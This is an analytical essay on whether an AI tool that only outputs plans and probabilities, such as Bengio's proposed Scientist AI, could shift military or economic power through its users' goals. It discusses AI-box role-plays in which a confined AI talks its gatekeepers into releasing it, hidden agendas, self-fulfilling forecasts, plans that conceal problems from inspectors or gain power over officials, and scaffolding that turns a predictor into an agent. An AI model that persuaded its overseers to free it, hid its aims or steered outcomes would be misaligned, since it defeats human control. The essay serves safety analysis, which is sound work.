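# Can an AI research tool that only produces plans and data pose strategic risk without goals of its own?

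## The claim and the terms it uses

A plan-only tool is an AI system that outputs only information, such as answers, designs, data, forecasts or plans, which people can then use or ignore. For example, an engineer might ask for a propeller that is lighter than her firm's current model and withstands the same loads. The tool returns a drawing, a list of materials and an estimate of how much farther an aircraft could fly, and does nothing further. The engineer can then build the propeller, change the drawing or delete the file.

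Several researchers have proposed building advanced AI along these lines, arguing that a system with no aims of its own has no reason to deceive or resist the people who run it. But the propeller would fit a long-range military drone as well as a crop-survey aircraft, and the engineer's employer may have many aims of its own. The claim is therefore that a plan-only tool could shift military or economic power without having goals, because people would supply the goals and carry out the plans. This claim is easy to accept or dismiss too quickly because "tool", "agent" and "risk" each have several meanings.

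### Three properties of an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe agency as a combination of three properties, each of which comes in degrees: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, for instance in reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may have great intelligence but no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some states of the world to others and choosing outputs to bring them about.

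Goal-directedness is the hardest of these terms to define. In the paper's examples, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, since the data alone then determine what it should output. If its designers give one category twice the weight of another, the classifier favours that category for a reason that isn't in the data, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a preference.

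A language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no goals in this sense. Developers usually train such a model further to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters like, which typically makes it goal-directed. So on this account, an ordinary chatbot probably has goals to some degree, even if it only produces text.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to escape human control, so taking away any one of them would remove most of that danger. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would only estimate how probable statements are. It would have intelligence but no goals and very few affordances.

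### Four kinds of system

The three properties separate four cases that the word "tool" can blur.

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool, such as a calculator | High in one field | Displays a result | None |
| Oracle without goals | High in many fields | Answers questions | None |
| Goal-directed model confined to text | High in many fields | Answers questions | Some |
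| Agent | High in many fields | Sends messages, runs code, spends money | Some |

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system confined to answering questions, and it may or may not have goals. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted pocket calculators as narrow oracles already beyond human ability, and he thought a general oracle could be either a tool with no agency or a rational agent whose only permitted act is to answer (as summarized in Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15*, 2014).

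Those two general oracles would look the same to a user. "Only outputs text" describes a system's interface, while "has no goals" describes the system behind it, and neither implies the other.

Stuart Armstrong, who studied oracles at Oxford, argues in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that the best tool for a model that has goals but can only type would be persuasion. It could offer its keepers wealth or an end to disease, or play on their rivalries, until someone gave it more power. His evidence is a set of five role-plays in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the confined AI and other people played its gatekeepers, each with a ten-dollar reward for keeping him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of them. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence of how often a guarded laboratory would give way, but they show that a text channel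 is an affordance. Bengio and colleagues likewise grant that a system sealed in an isolated computer can still act through its operators.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model without goals can have an interface that does much more than output text. Scaffolding is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, feeds the results back and can carry out its suggestions. A user could write scaffolding that prompts a goal-free model for what an agent would do next to achieve some end, carries out the answer, reports the result and prompts it again. The model and scaffolding together are then an agent whose goal is text the user typed, although the model itself is unchanged. Grace gives the milder example of a program that continuously reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books, with no human directing each step and no outcome that it is trying to reach.

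The term "plan-only tool" describes a system's interface, so whether the system has goals has to be established separately.

### Where the idea came from

People discussed AI that only answers questions long before anyone could build a persuasive example. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom. Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* warned that a powerful optimiser without human values would be frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the fullest early treatment, defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and reviewed ways of controlling it. The paper was concerned with a superintelligent system that had flawed goals of its own.

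Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this worry assumed too much. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. (Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to an exchange a year earlier between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.) The relevant passage, which another reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its model. Google Maps plans routes far better than its users can. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore, and it has no reason to trick the driver.

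Karnofsky then defined tools and agents in two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. For Google Maps, P might be the speed of the journey, D the road network and current traffic, and A a route. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays it, together with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well on P. If a better answer would require more data, the tool reports that as well, and a person decides whether to collect it. Karnofsky distinguished this from the oracles he had read about, which he took to be either confined hostile minds or minds carefully built to wish to be helpful. His tool had no wishes, so in the terms of the table it is an oracle without goals.

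Both versions run the same calculation, so the tool finds any plan an agent would have found, and a person can often perform the step that Karnofsky removed from the machine. He did consider people who want power, but in this passage he treated them only as people who might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and he proposed security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. He did not discuss there the possibility that someone might get what they wanted from the tool's display alone.

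Armstrong mentions in half a sentence that owners could use an oracle in selfish or destructive ways, then moves on to the oracle's own goals. Later in the same paper, he argues that a safe oracle should be much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI, because groups with opposed values would all want it to stay in its box and answer accurately. The difference between Hitler and Gandhi, he writes, is not relevant to a safe oracle. This is a good argument about engineering, but it also describes the problem of misuse, since an oracle that is safe in this sense would answer accurately whatever its owner's values.

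Bostrom's book went somewhat further. It notes, in Grace's summary, that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended, and that the various types of advanced AI hardly differ in what they could ultimately achieve, since each could more or less imitate the others. Another reader's notes on the book, *From Superinelligence* (sic), list among an oracle's drawbacks that it is a source of great power and might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues explicitly conceded that users could exploit Scientist AI to design weapons or tailor election propaganda, and that technical measures alone cannot remove such risks. So the proponents of goal-free systems mostly accept that users can do harm with them, but they have said much less about whether that harm could be large enough to change the balance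 of power.

### Strategic risk

Strategic risk is the risk of a change in relative military or economic power that is too large or too fast for others to offset. Because power here is relative, a tool that made every country's army twice as effective might leave the balance roughly where it was, even if it were dreadful in other ways. Speed matters separately from size. A rival that needs five years to copy a new weapon can't offset it by copying it in a war that lasts one year. The change can also fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage, since a state can lose its ability to deter one neighbour without anyone coming to dominate the world.

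Most misuse of AI does not pose strategic risk. A fraudster who uses a language model to write better letters may harm thousands of people, but he does not affect the standing of states or large firms. Some strategic risk involves no misuse in the usual sense. A government might ask for a better air-defence network without breaking any law or terms of service, and its neighbour's missiles might then no longer deter anyone.

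The strategic worry is chiefly about outputs that work, so it also differs from the worry about accidents, such as the propeller breaking in flight because of an error in the tool's drawing.

Strategic risk also differs from the risk of an AI system taking control, because power passes from some people to others rather than from people to a machine. Bengio and colleagues' argument that removing one of the three properties removes most of the danger is about loss of control. It does not cover what a government or a company might do with a goal-free system that works perfectly.

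### The argument in four premises

With these terms the claim becomes an argument:

1. An AI system can be highly capable without having goals.
2. Some people able to use such a system want power over others or would harm them.
3. The system's outputs can supply what those people lack.
4. The resulting gain can be too large or too fast for others to offset.

Therefore an AI system can pose strategic risk without goals of its own.

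The conclusion and most of the premises are claims about what can happen, which makes each premise fairly easy to grant. This wording also makes it easy to miss that the premises have to be true together, of one system and one set of people. For example, goal-free systems might be good enough to improve a propeller, while only systems with goals produce designs that could upset a military balance. It would then be true that a capable system can lack goals and that some AI outputs can shift power, but the conclusion would not follow. The premises about users could fail to combine in the same way. People who would do great harm may have no workshop, money or trained staff, while organisations that have all of these may already employ designers nearly as good as the tool.

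The premise about motives is the least controversial of the four, since states and firms routinely seek advantage over one another. The difficult part is "able to use", which depends on who controls access. The premise about what people lack is much less secure. Our engineer's drawing would help a firm with a good workshop and no aerodynamicist a lot, but would be of little use to a firm with neither a workshop nor machinists. Some of what a machinist knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not convey. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the tool raises a user's chance of success compared with working without it. Even a large uplift may not change the strategic balance if rivals have the same tool, or if they learn of the new aircraft early enough to prepare.

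The claim is only that the goals need not be in the machine. A person and a tool together have intelligence, affordances and goals, so the pair is an agent and the danger does come from agency, but this does not rebut the claim. Grace observes that goal-directedness and human oversight are broadly substitutes: the more a person directs a machine, the less it has to direct itself, but somebody or something must have the goal. The location of the goal matters in practice because removing all preferences from a model does not change the preferences of its users.

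The danger would also remain if the premise about capability without goals were false. If any system clever enough to matter inevitably acquired goals, the words "without goals of its own" would be wrong, but ambitious people could still ask the system for designs, and the designs could still work. There would also be a further risk, because the tool might shape its answers to suit itself. Armstrong mentions brilliant technology with hidden flaws that no human inspector could detect.

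A system with goals, however, might refuse a harmful command. In the discussion beneath Grace's notes, the science writer Clay Farris Naff imagined a dictator controlling an obedient oracle and saw this as a reason to give the machine some autonomy, including the ability to refuse a genocidal command. He has a point, but autonomy helps only if the system's goals are good and its builders can tell that they are. With a goal-free system, any refusal has to come from the people who control access to it or from a guardrail, an automated check that withholds an output judged too likely to cause harm.

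## Whether a capable AI system can lack goals

Some narrow AI systems are already highly capable without having goals. Programs that predict how proteins fold do so far better than any person, and they have no preference about which proteins exist or what biologists do with the predictions. Bengio and colleagues cited such programs in 2025 as evidence that AI can speed up science without agency, and suggested that systems trained on a single domain might be enough for most scientific work for now.

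The premise is less certain for a system that can answer difficult questions in almost any field, including questions about what people will do. The most detailed proposal for such a system is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing at LawZero, a Montréal non-profit.

### From theories to probabilities

The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories to explain a set of observations. Each theory consists of statements linked as causes and effects, and it gets more weight the shorter it is and the better it predicts the observations. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight. Bengio and colleagues think this works against hidden agendas, because a theory that also contained instructions for pursuing a goal would be longer and would probably predict the data less well. They add that the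 threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Suppose X is "the grass is wet" and Y is "it rained this morning". On one theory, it rains on 20% of mornings and a sprinkler runs on 30% of the dry ones. The grass is then wet on 44% of mornings (20% from rain and 24% from the sprinkler), so the probability of rain given wet grass is 20/44, or about 45%. On a rival theory that starts out equally likely, the sprinkler is broken and only rain wets the grass. Taking both theories into account raises the probability to 62.5%.

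With two theories and two causes, a person can calculate the sum on paper. Most real questions have far too many possible causes to add up, so the designers would train a neural network to approximate the sum, using examples generated by the world model. More computing power should make the approximation more accurate.

Two features of the inference machine are meant to prevent it from having goals. It keeps no memory between queries, so asking the same question twice gives the same answer, and no plan can carry over from one question to the next. Each question also has one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so the machine cannot choose an answer for its effects. However, if a question assumes something impossible, the formula divides zero by zero and any answer fits. The designers would have to detect and reject such questions.

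A system that returns only probabilities can still help someone design things. Our engineer could write a program that generates a thousand propeller shapes and gets from the system the probability that each will withstand the required load. The program would discard the weak shapes and show her the lightest of the rest. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process for research. The system identifies the experiments likely to best distinguish between rival theories, people carry them out, and the results become new data.

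### Keeping claims apart from facts

A language model learns by predicting how human text continues, and human text is full of people pursuing goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want their system, the Predictor, to explain such text without learning to imitate it. Another component, the Explainer, suggests hypotheses for the Predictor to assess. Before training, software would label direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It would label nearly everything else as a record that someone said something, with the source and date.

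For example, the Flat Earth Society states in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Scientist AI would learn as a fact only that the society published this in 2025. It would have to estimate the probability that the Earth really is accelerating upward, which is a separate statement that the data doesn't include as a fact. The designers require the Explainer to include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations for why someone made it, alongside any others it finds, such as error or dishonesty. If a robot in a novel begs its owner not to switch it off, Scientist AI would likewise treat the line as evidence about novels. A language model might continue the line in the robot's voice, while Scientist AI would only have to explain why someone wrote it.

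Bengio and colleagues specify what this labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that, outside mathematics and the formal sciences, the data consist mostly of claims. The system would have to learn what "X is true" means from fields with many measurements, then apply it to fields with few. They expect this to work because one underlying fact can explain many separate reports, but they treat it as an assumption that should be tested experimentally. The assumption matters a good deal for strategic questions because a rival government's intentions, unlike the properties of a propeller, are known mostly from what people have said about them.

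### Training that ignores consequences

The other main requirement in *Safety from Honesty* is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards, penalises or selects a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its answers. Training a chatbot on human ratings doesn't meet this requirement, because developers reward answers for their effect on the raters, and the chatbot may learn to flatter.

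Suppose two versions of a model forecast crop prices equally well on the existing data, but one version's forecast would calm the market if published and the other's would cause a panic. The training process must not favour the calming version, even though most people would prefer it. Developers usually save several versions during training and choose among them later, but here they may compare them only on fixed data. If a published forecast moves the market, that observation can be added as an ordinary record to the data for a later training run, but it can't affect the current one.

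The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The restriction is on rewarding it for them.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They consider any rearrangement σ of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and swaps only futures that were equally likely at the outset. Applying σ to a Predictor Q gives σQ, which treats each future as Q treated the one it was swapped with. If J is the score that training tries to reduce, then J(Q) must equal J(σQ), and each training step must treat Q and σQ alike. A training process that favoured one of two equally likely futures would break this symmetry. Bengio and colleagues admit that the condition is strong and difficult to verify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule still needs work.

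### What the safety theorem bounds

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, gives an upper bound on the probability of this. A Predictor is dangerous in this sense if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the probability of some specified harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that withheld every answer.

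To derive the limit, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training score, so that those in one band fit the data about equally well. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. Now assume that training can multiply the dangerous share of a band by at most some factor C. Whatever band a training run has reached, at most C × R of the Predictors it could have produced there are dangerous. Averaging over the bands gives the theorem:

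probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In the authors' example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a disaster requires it to pass 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The authors call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure is so small only because it does. If a network had learned to overlook one kind of manipulation, that single flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The true R would include such cases, and nobody has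 measured it.

They argue that C should be small because training could favour the dangerous Predictors only through an accidental correlation. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how small C is. They note in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be far less rare if the training score barely penalises the kind of errors they make.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The wider safety case also rests on the assumption that a perfectly honest Predictor would be safe behind its guardrail, but many individually acceptable answers could be harmful in combination.

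The theorem is about hidden goals in the Predictor. Its scope explicitly excludes intentional human misuse of an honest Predictor and the safety of any agent that someone builds around it. One example given of a harmful event is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, possibly a third party, which is close to strategic risk as used in this report. But the theorem limits only the probability that training produces a Predictor whose own misjudgements let this happen. It would still hold if a company asked honest questions, received honest answers and used them to ruin its competitors.

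LawZero has not yet published an experiment that tests the theory on a trained Scientist AI. The paper reports none, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026), which announced it, presents experiments as proposals. LawZero's publication list, *Research*, includes an experimental study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no test of a Scientist AI Predictor. The first premise is therefore supported for general systems only by a design and a conditional proof, which is considerably weaker support than the protein-folding programs provide for narrow systems.

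### Planners and agents need similar machinery

Karnofsky's tool and agent both calculate which action would best achieve an aim, but only the agent carries it out. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that a system able to make this calculation for open-ended aims would need much the same internal machinery as an agent, because it would have to model the world, come up with possible actions, predict their effects and compare them.

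Google Maps avoids most of the difficulty because it only chooses among roads, and drivers know roughly what taking a road involves. A tool that searched every possible way to end a disease would also find plans with side effects nobody had thought to exclude, and displaying the plan might not reveal them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary could omit a drawback that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

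Scientist AI separates some of this machinery from the Predictor. In the propeller example, an ordinary program generates the shapes and compares them, and the engineer can read its code. But the Predictor must still do some planning, because predicting a general's next move requires working out what a competent general would plan. Bengio and colleagues accept that a good model of the world will include models of people who scheme. They distinguish predicting a plan from choosing outputs to advance it. A historian, for example, can reconstruct Napoleon's plan for invading Russia without wanting to carry it out.

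Predicting schemers is different from scheming, but a neural network trained to predict them might still develop a hidden planner with its own goals. Proponents of the distinction reply that such a planner would have to appear in the system's written explanations or cause a consistent pattern of errors, and that such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance and training penalises it. They concede that a network could hold beliefs that it never states, so this problem is only partly solved.

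Yudkowsky's point counts against the view that a planner becomes harmless if it can't carry out its own plans. It does little to rebut the claim that a tool that only produces plans could shift power, since people can still act on them.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle, a system that only answers questions, still affects the world if people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues warn against training an oracle to be accurate over the long run, because making the world more predictable is a good way to achieve that accuracy. Even an oracle without this incentive can make self-fulfilling predictions, since publishing a forecast can help bring about the event.

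Suppose a town asks an AI system how likely its shops are to run out of flour this week. If the system publishes 90%, people rush to buy flour and the shelves empty, but if it publishes 5%, nobody hurries and the shelves stay full. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the system publishes. That could be a hidden preference, which wouldn't make the system any less accurate.

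The 2025 reply is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely a shortage would be if nobody saw the answer. That question has a single answer, say 10%, and the system has nothing to gain by distorting it. But the 10% applies to a week in which nobody reads the forecast. Once the town publishes it, shoppers may react and make it wrong. The method therefore works best where people's reactions matter least, such as in estimating the strength of a propeller blade. It is less suited to forecasting a bank run or a rival's mobilisation, where those reactions may be most of what the user wants to know about.

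*Safety from Honesty* accounts for the way publishing a forecast can change the outcome. The Predictor estimates how likely a shortage would be if the town published 5%, 10% and so on, and the surrounding software looks for a figure that would still be right after publication. If several figures qualify, the software chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. Whoever writes these rules has considerable influence over the published figure.

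The paper also uses a small example to show how much consequence invariance helps here. A counter moves one step left or right at each turn. If the published forecast is between one quarter and three quarters, the probability that the counter moves right equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A Predictor with a goal could use this to push the counter towards +5, for example, from any position. A Predictor that fully met the symmetry condition couldn't, because any push at +3 would need an equal and opposite push at −3. The condition therefore rules out most targets in this example, but the Predictor could still push the counter towards zero from both sides, since that pattern is symmetrical.

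### Asking for plans

Plans raise a difficulty that forecasts do not. Bengio and colleagues concede that the risks of instrumental goals could return if people ask Scientist AI for action plans, even though its training used no reward. An instrumental goal is a subgoal, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, that helps with almost any larger aim.

They describe two ways this could happen. One is that selecting plans with a high probability of success may amount to maximising a reward. Suppose a builder asks for the plan most likely to finish a bridge on time. Bridges run late when funding stops or officials intervene, so a plan scores higher if it secures extra money early and makes the contract hard to cancel. A plan that also hid problems from the inspectors might score higher still. The plan may therefore include a way to gain power over the town council, even though the system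 has no goal of gaining it.

An aim may also be difficult to achieve within the safety rules. The search for a successful plan then becomes a search for gaps in the rules. For example, if the builder forbids bribery, the best remaining plan might involve paying the inspector's cousin a large consultancy fee.

The Scientist AI proposal combines counterfactual questions with a guardrail. The counterfactual questions seem the weaker of the two here. They stop the system from influencing events through its answer by assuming that the answer has no effect, but someone who asks for a plan usually intends to carry it out. That leaves people or a guardrail to check the plan. The proposal is therefore strongest when the system estimates whether a statement is true, and weaker when it produces the plans that would be most useful to an army or a company.

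### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues note that a user can also deliberately give the system the goal it lacks, through scaffolding that repeatedly prompts it for what an agent would do next.

A gardener who wants her greenhouse at 22°C overnight might write a short program and connect it to a thermometer, a heater and a roof vent.

1. At 9 p.m. the thermometer reads 17°C. The program writes a question containing the target, the reading and the weather forecast.
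2. It asks how likely a gardener with this target would be to do each of three things next. The Predictor returns 93% for turning on the heater, 6% for waiting and 1% for opening the vent.
3. The program turns on the heater.
4. Half an hour later the thermometer reads 24°C. The program adds the earlier action and the new reading to its question and asks again. Turning off the heater and opening the vent now gets the highest probability, so the program does both.

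The cycle continues until morning. The Predictor has no preference about the temperature and keeps no memory from one question to the next. If the gardener changed the target to 12°C, the same Predictor would help cool the greenhouse. Her typed target provides the goal, the program's log the memory, and the heater and vent the affordances. Together with the Predictor's intelligence, they make an agent.

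This version predicts what a gardener would do, so it will probably manage the greenhouse about as well as the gardener whose actions it predicts. The program could instead estimate how likely each action is to bring the temperature to 22°C by midnight, and take the one with the highest probability. That version could find methods no gardener would think of, but it would also bring back the problems of searching for plans.

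Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and they recommend putting any agency the system needs into explicit scaffolding that people can audit. This has an advantage over a goal encoded in a network's weights, because anyone can open the gardener's program and read "22°C". But it protects other people only if somebody reads the program and has the authority to stop it. Although converting the Predictor into an agent took little more than a loop and a heater, the Predictor itself still has no goals, so the premise that a capable AI system can lack goals holds.

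### Competition from agents

Perhaps goal-free systems are possible but nobody will use them for anything important. Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be both cheaper and more intelligent than tools.

One argument for removing human supervisors is that they slow machines down. If a supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed unless the supervisor is removed. People may also come to make more errors than they catch. In advanced chess, where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Branwen writes that by around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that customers mostly want results. A driver, for example, uses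 directions because she wants to arrive.

On intelligence, Branwen argues that a system learns better if it can act, because it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed plan. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. In those cases, the agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, as a tool would.

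Branwen uses a very broad notion of action. It includes a network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely, which involves no preference about the world outside the computer. A system could make many such choices without having goals for that world. Bengio and colleagues similarly reply that scaffolding can search databases and run simulations for the Predictor, as long as success means a more accurate answer and the Predictor doesn't train on the effects of its own actions. It is an open question whether a system built this way could keep up with agents that learn from everything they do.

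Armstrong adds that, for a sufficiently capable tool, the best plan for almost any aim may be to turn the tool into an agent with that aim. Someone who asks for the best way to achieve an aim wants a plan that makes good use of the available resources, including the tool itself. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might have the owner consult the tool at every step and do whatever it recommends, which would have much the same effect. The tool could recommend this without any desire for freedom, since it may just be correct advice.

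By 2026 people were giving AI systems affordances without being advised to. They use agents heavily, especially to write software, and the leading companies compete to make agents more autonomous. Even LawZero includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI in its current research directions. Branwen's forecast of what people would choose to build has been largely accurate. His claim that tools must be less intelligent than agents is harder to judge, because nobody has published a comparison between a leading agent and a Scientist AI trained with similar resources.

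His argument about speed also depends on how much of the work is thinking. In trading or computer security, a company that has a person spend a minute approving each step may lose to a rival that doesn't. But if a company needs four years to build and test a new aircraft, and its engineers spend two weeks reviewing the tool's design, an agent that skipped the review would save about 1% of the time.

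## Human users as the source of the goals

The second premise, that some people able to use a highly capable AI system want power over others or would harm them, is plainly true. Whether these people make a plan-only tool a strategic risk depends on what else they would need and which of them could supply it.

### What a person would have to add

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made one of the best-known arguments that AI systems could take power from humanity. It concerns systems with three features. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents the effects of gaining or keeping power fairly accurately.

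*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* divides Carlsmith's six premises into two groups. The first two are that people will build systems that are agentic and strategically aware. The other four are that some of these systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, until humanity permanently loses control. The argument therefore doesn't cover a ruler who intends to take power with an AI system's help. But people already plan and understand power, so a person could supply the planning and strategic awareness to a machine that had only advanced capabilities.

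The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment discussed in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, can be adapted to show how a human user could supply the goals. In the usual version, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible works out that people are in its way, and turns them and everything else into paperclips. Suppose instead that the machine is just as good at manufacturing but has no wider plans and no understanding of power, while its owner has both. She decides what to ask for and when, keeps the work hidden, and pays for more copies of the machine whenever it succeeds. If she ends up ruling everyone else, it hardly helps them that the ambition was hers and not the machine's.

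The altered example shows that planning can come from outside the machine. It doesn't show that the machine's skill is the kind that brings power, since the world's best paperclip manufacturer might have little power beyond the stationery market.

The machine in the example also runs the factories, which a plan-only tool can't do. A plan-only tool can draft the plan and predict its consequences, so its owner needs to do less of the planning than the paperclip magnate. But she has to provide the objective and all of the labour, money and equipment. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals either, but the people behind it needed years of planning and detailed intelligence about the target. Few organisations other than states could have mounted the whole operation.

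### How a human-directed system differs from an autonomous one

A person and a tool together make an agent, but there are some reasons to think this agent would be easier to stop than an autonomous AI system.

Societies have long experience of restraining people. A court can imprison someone, an employer can dismiss him, and his rivals can buy off his supporters. He can also die, or lose the tool to somebody else. These checks don't work reliably on a machine with hidden goals and many copies, but they work on people only when the institutions around them are stronger than they are. The police can arrest a fraudster much more easily than they can arrest the leaders of the government that employs them. A dictator could also use the tool to protect himself, by asking how to improve his security and which advisers he could do without.

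Human plans may also be easier to detect than an autonomous system's, but only once someone starts carrying them out. An autonomous system could keep its intentions inside a neural network that nobody can interpret, whereas someone carrying out a tool's plan has to buy materials, hire people and give orders. Before that work begins, a user with her own copy of the tool can keep her questions and its answers to herself. She may even leave fewer traces than usual, because she no longer has to consult strategists, engineers and lawyers who might talk. And a state's visible preparations may not reveal its intentions, since a factory that makes drones for defence looks much like one that makes them for an invasion.

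Human attention also limits how much a person can direct. Someone who spends an hour on each plan and works 2,000 hours a year can review 2,000 plans in that time, while a group of autonomous systems can keep working without her. A reader's comment on Robert Wiblin's 2026 interview with Bengio describes one army with a system that answers questions about where to aim and another with a system that holds the gun and shoots. The second army has an obvious advantage, and the reader thought a business staffed entirely by AI systems would have a similar one over a business that only took their advice.

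This argument is convincing for contests decided in seconds, but less so where one good answer has large effects. Our engineer needs to review only one drawing before her employer makes ten thousand propellers from it. Her attention limits how many decisions she can make, but not how large their effects are. A large organisation can also employ many people to read the tool's answers.

These differences are all greatest for an isolated individual and smallest for a government, so they are least reassuring about the users who already have the most power.

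### Dual use and alignment

A tool with no goals of its own can pose strategic risk through the goals of its users. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed the balance of power because governments supplied the goals. A sceptic might reply that this is just dual use, and that knives, fertiliser and nuclear physics also serve good and bad ends without needing a special theory of risk. That is a fair complaint about novelty, but a sceptic who makes it still accepts that a tool without goals can pose a risk.

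Advanced AI would have a broader range of uses than most earlier dual-use technologies, since the same system could help with engineering, propaganda and military planning. This makes it harder to control by watching one industry or material. AI systems also keep improving, so a rule written for this year's system may not suit next year's.

A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a second nuclear arsenal costs about as much as the first. Cheap copying makes widespread misuse more likely because it would put the tool within reach of more people who want to do harm. It also reduces some kinds of strategic risk, since rivals could get the tool too, making it harder for any one state or company to stay ahead.

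Solving alignment would not necessarily prevent misuse. An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligning AI systems in this sense would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Someone who wants to use an AI system to establish a dictatorship needs one that reliably follows his instructions. If the system has other aims, his plan will probably fail, although the system might then take power instead.

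Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about goal-directed agents that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work and could dominate humanity, so their argument doesn't apply directly to a tool that only produces plans. But the parallel is fairly close, because a would-be dictator who relies on such a tool needs accurate answers, and training that makes the tool more honest makes it more useful to him.

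The reply is stronger if alignment means following the law or serving everyone's interests, because a system aligned this way might refuse to help. The two authors accept that some approaches to alignment need not increase the risk of misuse, but they think many current techniques plausibly do. They recommend more robust systems, external controls and, especially, good governance. The reply is weakest for a tool without goals, because it has no values that could lead it to refuse.

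Human-directed catastrophe requires less of the machine than autonomous catastrophe, so it would likely come first if there were a period in which capable tools existed and capable agents did not. But companies have been developing capability and autonomy together, so that period may be short or may never occur. The conclusion about strategic risk doesn't depend on which kind of catastrophe comes first.

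### The misuse that Bengio foresees

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could misuse an honest predictor such as Scientist AI. Besides weapons and election propaganda, they mention using it to incite social unrest, and to model voters' behaviour and the effects of the media in order to suppress opposition or destabilise a government. Users might also turn the system into an unguarded agent with scaffolding, for military or economic purposes.

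These uses require different resources from the user. A weapon design is useless to someone who can't build the weapon. Modelling voters is mostly estimating probabilities, which is what Scientist AI is for, and a governing party already has the officials and money to act on the estimates.

Suppose a ministry asks how likely a large protest would be in each of fifty cities if fuel prices rose by 10%. It could use the answers to delay the increase where people would suffer most, or to decide where to ban public gatherings in advance. The question and the correct answers are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only these can't tell which use the ministry intends. The forecasts might be poor, since they depend on what people say about their intentions and on how they react to the government's preparations. But a government that wants to discourage protest may not need very accurate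 forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues propose security around the system and a guardrail against such uses, but they also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that his mathematical guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse.

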